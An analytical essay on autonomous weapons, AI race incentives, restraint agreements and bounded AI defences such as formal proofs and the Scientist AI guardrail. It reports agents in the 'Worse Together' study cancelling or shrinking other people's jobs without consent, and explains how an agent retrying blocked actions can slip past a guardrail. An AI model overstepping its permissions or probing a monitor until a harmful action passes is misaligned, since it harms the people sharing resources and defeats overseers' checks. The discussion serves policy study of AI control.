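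Terminal guidance is the usual answer to losing the video link. The pilot picks a target while the video still works, and software then locks on to the target's image and steers by the drone's camera. If the software takes over for the last 500 metres, a drone flying at 20 metres a second steers itself for 25 seconds, toward a target a person has already chosen.

Terminal guidance seems to help a lot, but the evidence is weak. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets. A month later Kateryna Bondar, who also co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, reported that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her report relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers. Manufacturers advertise similar gains, but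 they profit from selling the guidance modules, and neither army has published a controlled comparison. The best crews may also get the best drones, which would make the guidance look more effective than it is.

Even a much smaller gain would be worth paying for. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $100:

| Hit rate without the module | Hit rate with it | Cost per hit without | Cost per hit with |
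|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | $3,333 | $800 |
| 30% | 40% | $1,667 | $1,500 |

At these prices, the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth.

According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation aids were routine in Ukraine by mid-2026, though most drones may not have had them. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for about five days of drone use at 200,000 a month.

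Fibre-optic drones overcome jamming without autonomy. The drone unreels a thin glass fibre as it flies, which carries the video and the pilot's commands in place of a radio link. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact, and the enemy can't locate the pilot by tracing radio signals. Russia began using these drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The spool is heavy, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the range. But the drones' success shows that an army can respond to jamming by improving the control link instead of making the weapon more autonomous.

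Few weapons seem to operate entirely without a pilot. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same analysis, CSIS describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, but the first statement is more specific and probably more reliable.

### More drones than pilots

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and CSIS counts three to six people for a single first-person-view drone to hit a target. Each drone needs a pilot, and the mission also needs someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander to decide on the attack.

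Most of the possible reduction in crew comes from automating the flying. Five drones attacking together require five pilots and three others, a crew of eight. If one pilot supervised all five drones, the crew would fall to four, and the commander would still approve every target.

Approving drone strikes takes far fewer people than flying the drones by hand. Suppose 300 drones have to strike within ten minutes, and an officer needs 30 seconds to approve each target. The force would need 15 officers, compared with 300 pilots. A shortage of people is therefore a strong argument for drones that fly themselves, but a much weaker one for drones that choose whom to attack.

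Russia's long-range attacks show that a military can launch drones in large numbers without having them choose their own targets. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities, almost 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. Most such drones fly to coordinates that people enter before launch. This works against fixed targets such as power stations, but not against a moving truck.

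A force can also run short of people to choose targets. Software may then do much of the choosing, while a person formally approves each target. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military denied that it let software choose its targets and said that analysts checked each one independently. If the report is right, a system that only made recommendations led to very fast killing with little real review. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes similar concerns at a hearing in Washington in September.

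### Why commanders want control

Armies have their own reasons to keep people in charge. The most obvious is the risk of friendly fire, as the Patriot accidents show. Another is that an enemy can deceive autonomous systems. In an American military test, engineers spent days training a sensor system to recognise marines, then challenged eight of them to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree. Decoys fool human pilots too, but a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy until somebody updates it.

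Mistakes can also start or widen a war. If an autonomous weapon fires on a foreign ship, that ship's government can't easily tell a software error from an order. A person who is unsure can hold fire and call a superior, and a commander may accept losing a drone to avoid a wider conflict.

The laws of war also require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plans, which a drone's software may have no information about. Commanders can face trial for unlawful attacks, and a court may struggle to establish anyone's intent if nobody chose the target.

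None of this requires a person to approve every shot. A commander can limit a weapon to a certain area, time and type of target, such as radar sets in a zone without civilians.

### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *"Autonomy in weapon systems"*, which dates from 2012. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require them to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

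Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most weapons that would choose their own targets, once before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Officials can also waive the review in an emergency.

By March 2019 no weapon had needed this review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In 2023 an official said the new process had started but some of its details were classified, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

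On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and then review it every year. CSIS wants the new version to cover software that picks targets for other weapons, because a program in a command post may make the decision to kill that a drone then carries out.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026).

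The Pentagon is spending heavily on autonomy. The group that develops its autonomous systems started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Much of the requested money could pay for drones that still have pilots, so the budget is weak evidence of how much control people will give up.

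### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and it refused to drop either ban. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that today's leading models are too unreliable for such weapons, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

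On March 3 Hegseth declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the March 3 designation by two votes to one, as Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on November 20, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case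 Next?*

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That ban is narrow, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change to them wouldn't loosen the ban. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) ask whether a contract can do that.

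OpenAI also relies on a technical limit. Its models run only in data centres, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That should keep its models from controlling a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in a data centre could still choose the target for a connected weapon, and CSIS wants the directive to cover that kind of software.

The dispute shows that a supplier can lose business by insisting on limits. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. But the dispute doesn't show that the limits made the American military less effective. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, the limits had never held back the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon's argument was about who decides and what might fail in future.

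### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

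*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker during the last night. Around 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both terms were gone, after Russia reportedly objected. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks states that want one will have to pursue it elsewhere.

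This process will put no binding limits on autonomous weapons for at least the next two years, so any limits will depend mostly on each country's own rules and on what its rivals do.

### Which decisions are under pressure

The case for autonomy varies greatly from one military function to another:

| Function | Time to decide | Contact with a person | Pressure toward autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
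| Point defence of a ship or base | Seconds | Usually good | Strong |
| Terminal guidance | Seconds | Often lost | Strong, though fibre can replace it |
| Flying many drones at once | Continuous | Varies | Strong |
| Choosing each target | Seconds to hours | Varies | Strong only for brief or unreachable targets |
| Target policy and strategy | Hours to months | Good | Not shown |
| Nuclear command | Minutes or longer | Built to survive an attack | Not shown |

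Target policy means deciding what kinds of things a force may attack, where, and at what risk to civilians. A few people can settle this before any drone takes off, so automating it would save little time or labour. AI can still advise on it, or on strategy. CSIS expects command software to eventually make the decisions from detecting a target to choosing the weapon, because people won't be able to process the data fast enough. This forecast concerns individual attacks more than the aims of a war.

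Nuclear command is the strongest case for autonomy, because a long-range missile takes only about half an hour to arrive and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. But a country whose own submarines would survive the attack doesn't have to fire back before the missiles land. Waiting can also prevent a disaster. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

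Soviet leaders also worried that an attack might kill them before they could give an order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to detect nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with Moscow. According to former Soviet officers, the system then passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a deep bunker, so people still made the final decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

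## Can a developer or a state hold back while rivals deploy agents?

Biden and Xi gave up little by agreeing to keep nuclear launches under human control, since neither country has much to gain from automating them. A company that keeps its AI bounded while its rivals deploy agents may give up much more. Economists treat this kind of choice as a game, in which each player's result depends partly on what the others do.

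Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to hold back, by selling only bounded systems, or to deploy agents freely. These invented numbers show what each earns in a year, after paying for accidents, with company A's earnings first:

| | B holds back | B deploys agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| **A deploys agents** | 14, 3 | 8, 8 |

A earns more by deploying agents whatever B does. If B holds back, A earns 14 instead of 10, and if B deploys agents, A earns 8 instead of 3. B is in the same position, so both deploy agents and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

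The companies can do better if they face the same choice every year. If A breaks ranks, it gains 4 in the first year. But if B responds by deploying agents for good, A loses 2 in every later year. Let w be the weight A gives to each year's earnings relative to the year before. The later losses are then worth 2w/(1 − w) today, and holding back pays if

2w/(1 − w) ≥ 4, or w ≥ 2/3

The weight w is low if A is impatient, or if it thinks one company may soon win the market permanently. If B takes k years to notice what A has done, A collects its extra 4 for longer, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 2/3. With a two-year delay, w must be at least 0.82.

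### Two models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they see a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

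A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, these effects balance at s = μ/(e × n), or at full precaution if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

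| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information all make the race more dangerous. The effect of information is consistent with the repeated game, where holding back works only if rivals can see each other's behaviour. Teams in this model learn how capable their rivals are, so the leader knows how much safety it must sacrifice to stay ahead. They don't learn whether anyone is keeping a promise, and there is no later round in which to punish a team that breaks one.

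Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a later model with an explicit safety tax. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, p, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

where X is the computing it spends on safety, A and α describe how much safety that buys, and θ sets the size of the tax. If α is 0.5 and θ is 1, a developer that doubles its performance needs four times as much safety computing to keep the same odds. If θ is 0, it needs no more than before.

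In the model, if developers are identical, a government that makes computing more expensive to slow the race makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, where β describes how fast performance grows with computing. If θ is smaller, developers cut their spending on safety too, and the lost safety outweighs the benefit of weaker AI. Giving one developer extremely cheap computing always reduces the risk of disaster, because its rivals can't keep up and it can be careful, but a small subsidy can increase the risk.

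### How much does a lone defector gain?

The outcome of the repeated game depends heavily on the 14 that a company earns by deploying agents alone. If it earned 11 instead, holding back would last with a w of only one third. If it earned 30, w would have to be at least 0.91.

The gain is probably largest in AI research, because agents can help build better agents. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, measuring this effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. They found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When they included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes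 about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computing isn't the cause, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how far a developer would fall behind if it gave up AI help entirely. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the developer would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate while its rival progressed at 1.9 times. After a year, it would be about four and a half months behind. If the rival's rate were instead 1.4 times, which is METR's figure, the gap would be less than three months.

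A developer that used bounded AI would lose less than that. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate as a way to track automation. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. So Anthropic got much of its acceleration while people were still directing the research, though nobody has measured how much of it would remain if a person had to approve every step.

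Requiring approval would hold a developer back more as the AI got faster. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers must work for the pace of AI progress to double. AI improves through more computing and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, she thinks they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that researchers must work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, though METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own speedup.

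Suppose human checks cut that tenfold speed-up to fivefold. In Cotra's simple model, the search for better methods would then slow by a factor of √2, or about 29%. It would slow by less than half because it also depends on computing power for experiments, which the checks don't reduce.

But a lead in AI research may compound. Cotra writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case the repeated game hardly applies, because the loser may never get another round. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

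In other kinds of work, the advantage of having an agent may shrink or disappear once everyone has one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team only 30%, even though its agents could message each other. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, several times a night.

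This resembles the move from 10 to 8 in the game, but the study didn't test people without agents, or one person with an agent among others without one. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) came closer to the second case. In an experiment on choosing between two roads, a warning that others might follow the same tip made 50 GPT agents crowd onto one road, raising their average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people did better by taking the emptier road, averaging 44 minutes compared with 80 for the agents.

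### Cheaper safety or binding agreements?

Researchers disagree about what to do if agents give their owners a large advantage. One approach is to reduce the burden of safety enough that companies adopt it even under competition. Jensen and colleagues credit the term for this burden, "safety tax", to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked toward this goal. Leike, who shares the goal, writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies in a very competitive market can't bear a significant tax unless someone enforces the same standards on everyone. He expects that if safety research falls behind, people will have to slow or pause AI, which he calls "a very difficult coordination problem". He also warns that a performance tax could compound from one generation of models to the next.

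Others think governments and companies have to solve that coordination problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies on the way from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing each uses for research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan assumes the 75%, taking it from a forecasting group's worked example, so the model can't show how dangerous the race is. In the model, companies race despite the danger because each gets the full benefit of arriving first but ignores the losses its speed may impose on the others.

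One company's restraint achieves much less in this model, because its rivals slow down only partly. It may also leave the company far behind. A company that halves the share of its computing devoted to research finishes only about four months later, since its total computing keeps doubling every six months. But progress is so fast near the end that when its rivals finish, the company is still less than halfway along Gan's scale of capability.

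States face a similar problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that American and Chinese developers spend as little on safety as they can because coming second looks too dangerous. Its evidence is thin, because the AI companies it cites may have closed their safety teams for other reasons. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) rejects the argument that a company or country must go ahead because a rival will. He thinks neither country is ready to build advanced AI safely, and doesn't expect enough regulation in time. He is also trying to make safety cheaper through LawZero, which recently received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

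The two approaches change different numbers in the game. Cheaper safety reduces what a company gains by deploying agents alone, and inspections reduce the time it can do so unnoticed. With the other payoffs unchanged, holding back lasts only if w is at least:

| Gain from deploying agents alone | Rival notices after one year | Rival notices after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
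| 20 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A company that sees a one-in-five chance each year of the race ending for good can give next year's payoffs a weight (w) of at most 0.8 relative to this year's. If deploying agents would gain it 1, it would hold back even if its rival were slow to notice. If the gain were 4, it would hold back only if the rival would notice quickly, and if the gain were 20, it wouldn't hold back at all. So safety measures that give up little can survive poor inspection, but those that give up a lot need penalties. If a government catches half of all violations, a fine of 8 cancels a gain of 4 even in a single round. If it catches a tenth, the fine has to be 40.

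An agreement is also less likely to hold when more companies are involved. If each has an independent 95% chance of keeping it, three companies will all do so 86% of the time, but ten will do so only 60% of the time. Gan also finds that total risk rises as more companies join the race.

Inspectors can check limits on computing much more easily than limits on autonomy. The largest AI models need huge data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A developer, however, can change a software setting in minutes to let an agent act without asking for permission. A treaty could therefore limit computing more reliably than autonomy. But a limit on computing would hold back tools and agents alike, so it wouldn't give anyone a reason to prefer tools.

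METR's experience at Anthropic shows how hard inspection can be even when a company cooperates. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and partway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would help other companies trust an agreement, provided their own inspectors, or ones they trust, get the same access.

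### Restraint in practice

Companies have held back in several ways in 2026, mostly where they gave up little by doing so. For example, Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations. This may make its tests less realistic, but customers' agents can still use the web, so rivals gained almost nothing.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct could put the company at a greater disadvantage. As THE Journal reported in September, the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing tasks. Microsoft's models would have to let people shut them down, and give up on a task if they could finish it only by getting around the rules. Giving up would lower their scores on any benchmark that counts every finished task, though many buyers would presumably prefer an agent that gives up to one that breaks into a website. Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training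 when it was published, and a revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027, so the draft isn't yet evidence that a company will accept a real disadvantage.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to a common rule. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, and agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. According to Reuters, the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so each company gains as much as before from speeding up. In his model, if the companies kept racing, making each one spend 25% of its computing on safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. The auditors might still be useful later, because a rule on speed or autonomy would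 need people who already know how to inspect these companies.

Restraint has been tested for longer with older technologies. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought such weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. The United States held back for decades, mainly because it gave up so little by doing so. Both countries later joined a treaty that banned biological weapons but included no inspections. Despite the treaty, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

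Nuclear weapons offered a far greater advantage, and the first attempt to control them failed. Bengio recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before it accepted inspections, and tested its own in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. President John F. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. American promises to defend allies also helped limit the spread, but the treaty did not stop North Korea, which left it and built a bomb.

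Jensen and colleagues describe a model of AI races, based on this treaty, in which the leader shares some of its technology with a weaker rival that agrees to drop out. The deal works only if the two aren't too close in capability, so a country far behind might accept it, but companies a few months apart probably wouldn't.

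## Can bounded AI defend against agents built by others?

An agreement between developers doesn't bind criminals, governments that never signed it, or an agent that has escaped from its owner. Somebody still has to protect banks, hospitals and power grids from agents outside the agreement. If only an equally autonomous agent can do that, careful developers will have to build such agents too.

### Speed without autonomy

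Defence has four stages, and they differ in how much they need an AI that chooses its own actions. Here is how they might look at a bank:

| Stage | Example | Time available | What an agent could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Fix a flaw in the payment software | Days to months | Finding the flaw and writing the repair |
| Detect | Notice an unusual login | Seconds to days | Following up clues |
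| Judge | Decide whether a transfer is theft | Milliseconds to hours | Gathering more evidence |
| Respond | Freeze the account | Milliseconds to hours | Keeping up with an intruder who changes tactics |

Detecting attacks mostly requires speed. A program can score every login and payment without choosing anything for itself. However, if it checks 10 million events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take people about 33 hours, so software also has to judge many of them.

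The response can also follow a simple rule and still be fast. A household circuit breaker cuts the power in a fraction of a second when too much current flows. Similarly, American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. A bank can likewise freeze an account automatically and let a person decide later whether to reopen it, so the human review doesn't delay the defence.

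But a fixed response can also do damage. Disconnecting a hospital's network over a false alarm may harm patients as much as an attack would, and an attacker might set off the alarm on purpose. Fixed rules also work poorly against an intruder who moves from one computer to the next. An agent could track the intruder, but it would need only permission to read records and a short list of allowed responses, such as disconnecting a computer or cancelling a password. It would be a bounded system with a human on the loop, like a warship's automatic gun.

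### Proofs for 123 libraries

Prevention leaves defenders the most time, and it can produce defences that don't act. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (software that other programs reuse).

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of partly random inputs to find crashes. Such tests can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs of just eight bytes, and a computer that tried a million a second would need almost 600,000 years to get through them. The proofs instead cover every input under 64 MB for 239 of the test programs' entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).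 They show that the program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error.

Until recently, proving software correct took experts years. The best-known example, a proof for the operating system core seL4, took about 20 person-years and covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 17 years to read them, but nobody has to, because a proof checker that follows fixed rules can verify every step.

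The project shows how people can use an agent's work without trusting the agent. If Claude had included a false step, the checker would have rejected it, and the finished proof, unlike an agent, has no goals and needs no permissions. But the project doesn't show that tools can replace agents, because an agent did the work.

People do have to trust the statement that the proof establishes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing these has become the hard part. Claude's proofs assume a model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, while most phones and servers use other kinds of chip. A proof that a program won't crash also wouldn't rule out flaws that let intruders in. Claude has found such flaws in other projects, including software that let people skip the login or accepted forged certificates.

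### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proofs could end the race to fix flaws before attackers use them. Galois sells this kind of verification. Very little software has such proofs so far, so the race continues. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Most of the May figures below come from Openwall (2026), and the number of possible flaws comes from eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

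| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | About 23,000 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still without one tripled. The figures for the two dates aren't perfectly comparable because Anthropic removed duplicates from some of its totals in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

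Human review and repair limit how quickly flaws get fixed. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November, and they confirmed 94% of those as real. Maintainers must then write and release a repair, which takes about two weeks for a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to slow down, eWeek reports. An agent that changed the software without the maintainers' approval would avoid these delays, but a bad repair to a popular library could break thousands of programs. An agent that writes and tests the repair but leaves the release to the maintainer would avoid most of that risk.

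These figures don't include attacks, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders are winning. Other people do find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and attackers with similar models could presumably find them too. Older figures suggest that attackers are quick. The security firm Mandiant calculated that in 2023 attackers began using a flaw an average of five days after its repair came out, compared with 63 days in 2018 and 2019. A repair shows everyone where the flaw was, so it protects only those who install it promptly. For now, AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them, which gives attackers time to use them.

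### The Scientist AI guardrail

Bengio's group wants to use its Predictor, the planned AI with no goals, at the judging stage. An agent proposes an action, and the Predictor estimates the probability that it would cause a specified harm. If the risk is too high, ordinary code blocks the action.

In the version that Bengio and colleagues set out in July 2026, the guardrail compares acting with doing nothing. Let p be the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action if

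log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of harm, so the threshold α limits the factor by which an action may multiply those odds. Suppose a hospital sets the limit at 10, and an agent proposes a change to the drug records that would raise the chance of a wrong dose from 0.1% to 2%. The change would multiply the odds by about 20, so the guardrail blocks it.

Comparing an action with doing nothing keeps the guardrail from blocking everything in places that are already dangerous, such as intensive care. But it can also allow too much there. An action that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and the hospital's limit would allow it. An operator might therefore also want to cap the probability of harm. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the guardrail as using that simpler rule when LawZero launched.

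Companies can already get cruder versions. Fortune (2026) describes White Circle, a Paris start-up whose software checks the inputs and outputs of a company's AI models against the company's own rules. *OSGuard* (2026) tests an ordinary language model as a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. The model labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks an action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another.

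The explanation helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it also gives a badly behaved agent another try. If a guardrail misses 5% of harmful proposals and its misses are independent, an agent that tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting one through. Stopping the agent after three tries would cut that to 14%.

A guardrail can also check only the actions that an operator sends to it. OpenAI and Anthropic could have installed one on the agents that broke into websites in 2026, but a criminal won't install one on his own agent. A bank could use the Predictor to judge requests arriving from outside, but the Predictor would have only the request, not the instructions behind it. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues covers only the risk that the Predictor itself has hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing.

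LawZero hasn't yet shown a working product. It started in June 2025 with $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Its immediate goal was a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models, and it hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. In September LawZero (2026) put its new Canadian and German funding at up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Nobody can say yet how many harmful actions the guardrail would catch, or how much it would slow an agent down.

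### Too weak to be dangerous, too weak to protect

Yudkowsky thinks defences like these will fail against an AI strong enough to kill everyone. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that a developer can't make the world safe by building a weak AI and stopping there. In his view, computing gets cheaper and methods spread, so someone else will eventually build an AI that strong unless somebody keeps every other developer from doing so.

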